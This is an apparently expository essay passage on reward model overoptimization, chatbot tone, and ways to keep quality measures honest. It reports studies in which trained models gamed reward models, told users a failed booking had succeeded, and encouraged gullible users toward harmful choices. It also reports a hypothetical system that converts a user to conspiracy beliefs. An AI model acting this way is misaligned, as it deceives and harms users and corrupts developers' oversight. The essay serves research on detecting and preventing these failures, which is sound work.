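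Selecting the replies with the highest predicted scores can fail even without heavy tails if the predictor's errors depend on quality. In an example from the same study, the predictor is exact for very good and very bad replies but erratic for middling ones (within one standard deviation of average). Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all the highest scores still go to middling replies whose errors raised their scores, because those are much more common than exceptional replies. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected quality of the selected replies falls to 0 under extreme selection. By my calculation it approaches 1, but in both cases selection misses the very best replies.

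Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to a related problem. If longer answers were better in its training examples, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the range of those examples. Similarly, if all the replies used to train a predictor of cringe were gushing, it might learn that less sympathy is always better, and end up scoring an impersonal condolence letter above a warm one.

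Later studies have found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a developer can gain by collecting more comparisons. Their answer is roughly

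largest gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K, which corresponds to d² in the earlier formula, is how far the developer lets the chatbot move. They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. (For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.) If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling what 600 comparisons achieve would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. Collecting more data helps, but a developer can't expect it to make unlimited optimization safe.

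In all these experiments, another model supplied the "true" score, so the experiments measure only the gap between a predictor and its labels. Gao and colleagues note that labels can also differ from what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Changing the reader instead of the text

A system can improve its score by changing the readers, or which readers remain, as well as by changing the texts.

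The second is arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 300 of whom cringe at it, and 200 of those 300 leave. The share who cringe falls from 30% to 12.5% (100 of 800), although the writing has not changed. A developer who surveys only current users would record a large improvement.

Changing people's preferences is more troubling. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, and the system loses 100 points. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives it 100 points each time. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

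Bob's ratings all accurately reflect his reactions, so better measurement wouldn't help. A chatbot could benefit in the same way if users got used to flattery and began to find ordinary politeness cold. They would then sincerely rate the flattery higher.

People sometimes change for the better, and judging everything by the reader's original preferences can prevent that. A writer who at first can't bear blunt criticism may come to value it, but a system that served only her original taste would never give her the chance. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. They also note that the same mathematical example can seem sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it, so we can't identify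 good influence from the numbers alone.

Training on user feedback can teach a model to exploit people without changing their preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The model learned to talk users out of travelling or to say that the booking had succeeded, which leaves a user genuinely pleased until he learns that he has no ticket.

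In another setting, users asked for support while tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. The researchers made only some users respond well to encouragement to give in, and hinted in those users' descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average rating or a spot check of a few dozen conversations could easily miss this.

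The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using LLM judges to filter out bad conversations. Both helped less than they had hoped, and the filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users are exploitable. It does show that a system can learn to treat people differently according to how easily they are pleased. Some of this is desirable for tone, since a user who likes warmth should get more of it. But we can't tell from a rating whether the chatbot has respected a user's taste or exploited a weakness.

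### Markers that readers learn to notice

Readers also change in ways that make a system's score worse. Once people learn that a word is typical of chatbots, they may object to it even where it fits.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequencies in the abstracts of papers posted on arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" started to become less common after March and April 2024, when other researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Other words that chatbots favour kept becoming more common, according to Zamaraeva and colleagues' summary of the study. Geng and Trotta attribute such changes to people editing and adapting what the models write.

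This evidence is about authors, and only indirectly about readers. Authors may have deleted "delve" because it had started to annoy them, or only because they feared getting caught using AI. Newer models may also have used it less. Whatever the reason, a list of telltale words from early 2024 would have become a worse guide within months. It would also have missed "rather than", which became common later.

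A predictor trained on readers' reactions becomes outdated in the same way, and optimization may speed this up. Suppose a developer finds that readers are tired of "you're not broken" and trains the chatbot to avoid it. Some other reassuring phrase will score best under the new predictor, and the chatbot will use it in millions of conversations, where readers may come to recognize it too. The new phrase might have been a real improvement when the developer tested it and still become irritating, because its high score led the chatbot to use it so often.

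A developer can respond by collecting new reactions and retraining. This keeps the measure current, but each fix is temporary unless the chatbot also becomes more varied or learns to reassure people only when they need it.

### What a pleasant tone can cost

Even a perfect measure of readers' reactions to tone would miss other things people want from a reply, such as truth.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with known answers.

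The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user also mentioned feeling sad. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

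To check that the training itself wasn't to blame, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. Shi and colleagues trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites of them. On the four benchmarks that both studies used, scores fell by an average of 5.6 points after training on the original replies and 3.2 after training on the warm ones, although individual results varied widely. They conclude that the main problem was training on conversations unlike the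 test questions.

The results of the two controls may be less contradictory than they look. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, whereas Shi and colleagues compared rewritten replies with the original ChatGPT ones, which may have been worse already. The cold control is a cleaner test of style, but it can't show whether warmth does harm or bluntness helps. The studies also used different models and different amounts of data.

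Shi and colleagues' next experiment is more informative about honesty. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions. Warm training on it did little damage to general knowledge, but it lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts answers it gives without pressure. The scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When the researchers instead used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for false beliefs and a warm one for emotional support, the models scored 42%, 51% and 62%.

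A preliminary test with reinforcement learning, on one model, also increased empathy but reduced factual recall and honesty. Most of the models tested were small, and larger ones may be less affected. The evidence suggests that a model can be warm without becoming less accurate, but that a developer who rewards warmth everywhere risks making the model less honest.

Changing the tone can't remove every conflict, because sometimes the content itself hurts. A user who asks whether her novel is ready for publishers may wince at an honest "no", however tactfully the chatbot puts it. A system trained only to prevent wincing would learn to tell her the novel is ready even when it isn't.

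## Which safeguards keep the measure honest?

Video engineers faced this problem before chatbot developers did. Netflix had fitted VMAF to viewers' ratings, and other companies began using it to compare codecs, the programs that compress video. A codec developer could then benefit from a higher VMAF score even if viewers saw no improvement.

### How Netflix repaired VMAF

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) showed in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* that VMAF scores were easy to raise. They adjusted the contrast of four clips before compressing them, but didn't ask viewers what they thought of the results. On one clip, the adjustment raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM, the older measure, fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

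*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) compared gains in VMAF, a video quality score, with viewers' preferences. A program searched for the contrast and sharpening settings that raised VMAF most on a collection of 618 videos. The most effective filter raised the score by a median of 50%, and by 218.8% in the most extreme case. Then 114 viewers compared processed versions of six videos with each other and with the originals. Processing had raised VMAF by 46% on average, but viewers chose the original over the processed version 58.3% of the time.

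Netflix's engineers had already found the cause, which Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains. One component of VMAF estimates a gain g, which is roughly how strong the contrast in the copy is compared with the original. Compression normally pushes g below 1. If someone multiplies the brightness of the whole picture by 1.5, g becomes 1.5, and the copy scores higher than a perfect copy would. The repair, called "no enhancement gain" or NEG, caps the gain:

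g → min(g, 1)

A similar cap applies to the component that measures lost detail. These are the scores for one frame of a test video, without the usual cut-off at 100:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF with NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast enhanced | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by an encoder tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

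The tuned encoder beats the normal one on the old score and loses to it on the new one.

Li concedes that sharpening and contrast can make a picture look better to viewers if someone applies them well, but NEG doesn't count that improvement. One of the methods that Siniukov and colleagues tested raised VMAF by 37% on average, and viewers ranked its results above the originals. In Li's tests on compressed and resized videos, NEG predicted viewers' ratings as well as VMAF did. But *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (2021), which compared a large number of codecs, found that NEG correlated less well with the quality viewers perceived.

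NEG could be gamed too. Siniukov and colleagues raised NEG scores by about 6% on average and by up to 23.6%. The developers of AV1, a widely used video format, later added a setting that tunes their encoder for NEG itself (AOMedia, *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*). Netflix still thinks the trade-off is worthwhile, and NEG is on by default in the 2026 version of VMAF that Bampis and colleagues announced.

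A chatbot developer could copy the idea by capping the credit for warmth, so that a reply earns nothing extra for being warmer than one readers already found warm enough. As with NEG, the score would then not reflect the preferences of people who really did want more.

### Adjusting a ranking for length and formatting

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. The votes feed a public ranking, which gives developers a reason to produce whatever wins votes. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that language models can climb such rankings by exploiting voters' preference for lists, bold text and emoji.

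In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced an adjustment called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two replies, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length,

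z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so replies of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) hardly differ, with z = 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ a lot, with z = 0.33. The full version has separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. The program estimates γ from the votes along with the chatbots' scores, so a chatbot no longer gets credit for votes that its length alone would predict.

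Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking noticeably. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version in which the coefficient for length was 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings. That version also adjusted for emoji and for tone, which a language model labelled. Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model dropped, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

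Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a very small, carefully chosen fraction of the votes was enough to reorder the leading models.

One objection to style control is that some readers want the formatting. Someone following a recipe may choose the numbered list because it is easier to cook from. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, and the adjustment can't separate the extra information from the extra words. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and say they would need randomized trials to settle it.

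The objection is even stronger for tone, because if a developer wants to know whether readers like a warmer chatbot, adjusting for warmth removes the effect they want to measure. Style control is more useful for diagnosing where a gain came from. If a new version wins 55% of votes before the adjustment and 50% after, the developer knows that the gain came with the style, and can then ask readers whether they will still like that style in two months.

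### Repairing the training signal

The adjustment changes a ranking but not the reward model used to train the chatbot. Three recent methods more directly address the gap between a reward model's scores and people's reactions.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw that models trained for creative writing padded their texts and appended long explanations of how well the texts met the user's request. To stop this, they replaced the ordinary reward model, which scores each text separately, with one that reads two texts, writes a critique of both and then scores them. During training, the chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program picks one at random as the reference. Each answer earns +1 if the reward model scores it above the reference and −1 if not. Because the reference comes from the chatbot's current work, the standard rises as the chatbot improves.

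| Model | Mean length | Mean length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with an ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 |

The redundant explanations account for 359 of the 580 units of difference, so most of what disappeared was self-praise. This is another case of a less accurate judge giving better training results. On one set of creative writing, the new judge agreed with people's preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the old reward model. The researchers changed the training procedure at the same time, so the new judge may not be the only cause of the improvement.

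People judged Writing-R1, not Writing-Zero itself. Writing-R1 is a related model whose training started from a model that already wrote competently. On 166 items, people rated it better than its starting model 47 times, worse 13 times and the same 106 times. Compared with a version trained with the ordinary reward model, they rated it better 28 times, worse 18 times and the same 120 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

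The method in Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, deals with bad habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the chatbot's recent replies with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a rule against any it finds. A second model checks every new reply against the current rules, and the training score becomes

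score = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of rules broken

The program drops a rule once the chatbot stops breaking it.

Baldo and colleagues tried this on counselling and on short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The rules for counselling covered asking several questions at once, giving unrequested lectures and telling clients what they had realised before the clients said so, which is close to telling someone "you're not broken" when they never said they were. On a counselling test scored from 1 to 6, the model trained with evolving rules scored 3.80 and the other scored 3.37. On a creative writing test scored out of 100, they scored 60.5 and 54.8.

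Only models judged these results. The model that wrote the rules was also the main judge, which could have favoured the method, although two other models gave similar verdicts on the counselling. The original counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, but no psychologist or client rated the final replies, so nobody knows whether clients minded the habits that the rules removed.

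The researchers also tried repairing the reward model itself. They expanded its 30,000 training examples with about 15,000 pairs showing the bad habits, then trained a new chatbot against the updated model. The chatbot exploited that model through mostly different habits, and its test results again rose and then fell.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward model without retraining it. The type of reward model they use turns each reply into a long list of numbers h, and multiplies these by a list of weights w to get the score. The researchers collect pairs in which the model wrongly preferred a flawed reply to a sound one, and average the difference in h. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, along which the model is easy to fool. With one such direction, the edit is

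new w = w − α(w · v)v

At α = 1, moving a reply along v no longer affects its score. Values above 1 make the model penalise what it used to reward. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5.

The researchers tested the edit on matched pairs of replies. Lawyers wrote or revised the sound replies for the legal pairs, and a language model introduced the flaws. Across eight reward models, the edit raised the share of correct choices by 21.1 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted. The researchers report that accuracy on other kinds of flaw improved for all eight models, but in their table it fell slightly for three. The edit didn't target choices between sound replies and polished but faulty ones, and accuracy on those fell by about one point on average.

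No chatbot was trained with the edited reward models in these tests, and no readers rated any resulting text. The method also needs pairs of replies with a known right answer. For cringe, a developer would have to build these pairs from readers' reactions, for instance to replies that differ only in unrequested sympathy. The edit would then lower the reward for such sympathy in every reply, including for readers who welcome it.

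### Optimizing less

A developer can also accept that the score is imperfect and optimize for it less, most simply by stopping training early. In the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the counselling model trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 before falling to 3.37. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about three quarters of the evolving rules' final advantage, and the same was true for stories. This estimate slightly favours early stopping, because the researchers used the same test to find the peak and to measure it.

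The training score keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. Instead, they have to save copies of the model along the way, have people rate them, and stop when the ratings level off.

Another option is to pick at random from a chatbot's high-scoring replies instead of always taking the top one. If the program picks from the top tenth by predicted score, for example, no kind of reply can become more than ten times as common as before. In the earlier example of rare, huge scoring errors, such a pick would be one of the wrongly scored replies only about 1% of the time, and would still be about 1.2 standard deviations better than average.

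Picking at random from the better half of replies also limits repetition, since a phrase that appears in 5% of all replies can appear in at most 10% of those chosen. The average improvement is smaller, about 0.6 standard deviations in the same example. The limit applies to each round, so a developer who trains on the chosen replies and repeats the process five times could in principle make a rare phrase 32 times as frequent.

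Since small differences in score mean little, a developer could also treat replies within a point of each other as tied and choose between them based on accuracy or brevity.

The most cautious approach is to remove only clear irritants. The system would lose points for a phrase that most of a panel disliked but gain none for being especially inoffensive, so the scoring would be less likely to make its writing bland. However, the two people who annotated "rather than" seldom agreed, so a list of agreed faults would have missed most of what annoyed either one.

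A limit works better than a ban for a phrase that is tiresome only when repeated. By the earlier calculation, cutting the uses of "rather than" in a paper from seven to two lowers the chance of annoying a given reader from 52% to 19%, and the writer can still keep the phrase where it is most useful.

### New readers, later ratings and whole conversations

A panel of readers stops being independent once a developer starts choosing versions by its ratings. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on the same panel, and chance moves each version's average rating by about two points in either direction. The winner will typically score 3.7 points above the average for all 20, although it is no better than the others. Ratings from new readers whose reactions played no part in training or selection would reveal this. The developer can use these readers for one decision, but should then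 treat their ratings as training data and recruit others for the next decision.

New readers who each see one reply can't show whether people tire of the writing over time. To measure this, the developer has to randomly assign people to the old or the new version, let them use it for weeks, and ask for their reactions near the beginning and again at the end. People who stop using the chatbot should get the final questions too, since they may be the most irritated.

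How much text raters see at once also matters, because a rater who sees a single reply beginning with "Okay" has no reason to object. Baldo and colleagues used a counselling test that scored ten-turn conversations, and one of its five scores covered natural wording and freedom from repeated phrases. In the model trained on the reward model alone, that score fell much more than clinical accuracy did. It dropped from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 at the end, while clinical accuracy dropped from 3.66 to 3.54. Language models gave these scores, but people could judge whole conversations, reports or stories in the same way.

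Showing a reward model longer conversations isn't enough to stop a chatbot from exploiting it. When Baldo and colleagues trained the chatbot on up to four of its own replies in a row, it still learned to exploit the reward model, even though the reward model received the earlier replies.

Asking people about a quality may also change how they react to it. *Fix Your Netflix Experiment* (Janowski, Pinson and colleagues, 2026) examined this for video by having people choose a film and press a button whenever the picture quality disturbed them. A chatbot could have a similar button for users to press when its tone bothers them during their own work, so the developer wouldn't have to ask them about every reply.

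### Letting users set the tone

Users disagree about warmth, so measuring won't reveal one tone that suits them all. A tone setting lets each person choose, and it can also help when the same person wants different things at different times. On Arena (formerly LMArena), very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative replies beat them 54% of the time. The site's researchers think the negative replies win partly because some users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun.

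The objection is that people can use a setting to get flattery. A user with a hopeless business plan may turn up the warmth until the chatbot praises it, and will be pleased with the result even though the chatbot has become less useful to them.

Developers can reduce this risk by letting the warmth setting change an answer's tone but not its verdict. At the warm end, the chatbot might tell a novelist that her dialogue is lively but the book isn't ready for publishers because the plot stops halfway. At the blunt end, it might leave out the praise. A developer can test this by submitting the same flawed manuscripts and false beliefs at every setting and asking people who don't know which setting was used to record each reply's verdict. If the verdicts get kinder as the warmth increases, the setting is changing the chatbot's assessments as well as its tone.

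An explicit setting is also safer than a system that silently learns from ratings what pleases each person. The user knows about the setting and can change it, whereas the system may learn which users are easy to flatter. But many people never open a settings menu, so the developer still has to choose a good default.

### A plan for testing one change of tone

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to stop reassuring users who haven't expressed distress. The figures in this plan are illustrative, but the developer should set the real ones before seeing results.

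The target readers are the chatbot's regular users, so the developer invites a random sample of them, excluding anyone whose ratings helped to train or select the new version. The developer then randomly assigns those who agree to the old or the new tone. Participants use the chatbot for their own purposes and aren't told which version they have. Volunteers may be more patient than other users, so the developer should compare their past use with that of people who declined.

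**Sample.** The main question is "In the past week, did the chatbot's tone make you cringe?" Suppose 30% say yes with the old tone, and the developer would consider a fall to 25% worthwhile. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is

n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)²

which gives about 1,250 people in each group. If a fifth of them never answer the final questions, the developer needs to begin with about 1,560 in each.

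Everyone answers after one week and again after eight, and the decision depends on the second answer. Comparing the two shows whether readers liked the new tone at first and then tired of it. Everyone is also asked whether the chatbot seemed cold, because the simplest way to avoid presumptuous sympathy is to show none. Readers can mark irritating replies with a button, which helps explain the results but doesn't affect the decision.

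**Accuracy.** Before the trial, both versions answer the same 2,000 questions with known answers. In some questions, the user mentions being sad or states a false belief, because warm models did worst in those conditions. Human or automated graders check each answer against the key without being told which version wrote it. If one version is right and the other wrong on 5% of the questions, the difference in error rates has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

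**Decision.** The developer releases the new tone only if it meets all three conditions:

| Measure | Condition, allowing for the margin of error |
|---|---|
| Users who cringed, week eight | Lower than with the old tone |
| Users who found the chatbot cold, week eight | No more than 5 points higher |
| Wrong answers | No more than 2 points higher |

The developer tests for success once, after week eight. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would make a false success more likely. With five checks on equal batches of new users, for example, the risk of finding a difference by chance rises from 5% to about 14%. The trial stops early only for harm, such as a rise of more than 10 percentage points at week four in the share of users who find the chatbot cold. If the new tone fails, the developer can revise it, but has to recruit new readers for the next trial and report both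 trials.

If the new tone passes, the developer can release it to most users and keep a small random group on the old one for another six months. Asking both groups the same questions at the end would show whether the improvement lasted once the new tone had also become familiar.
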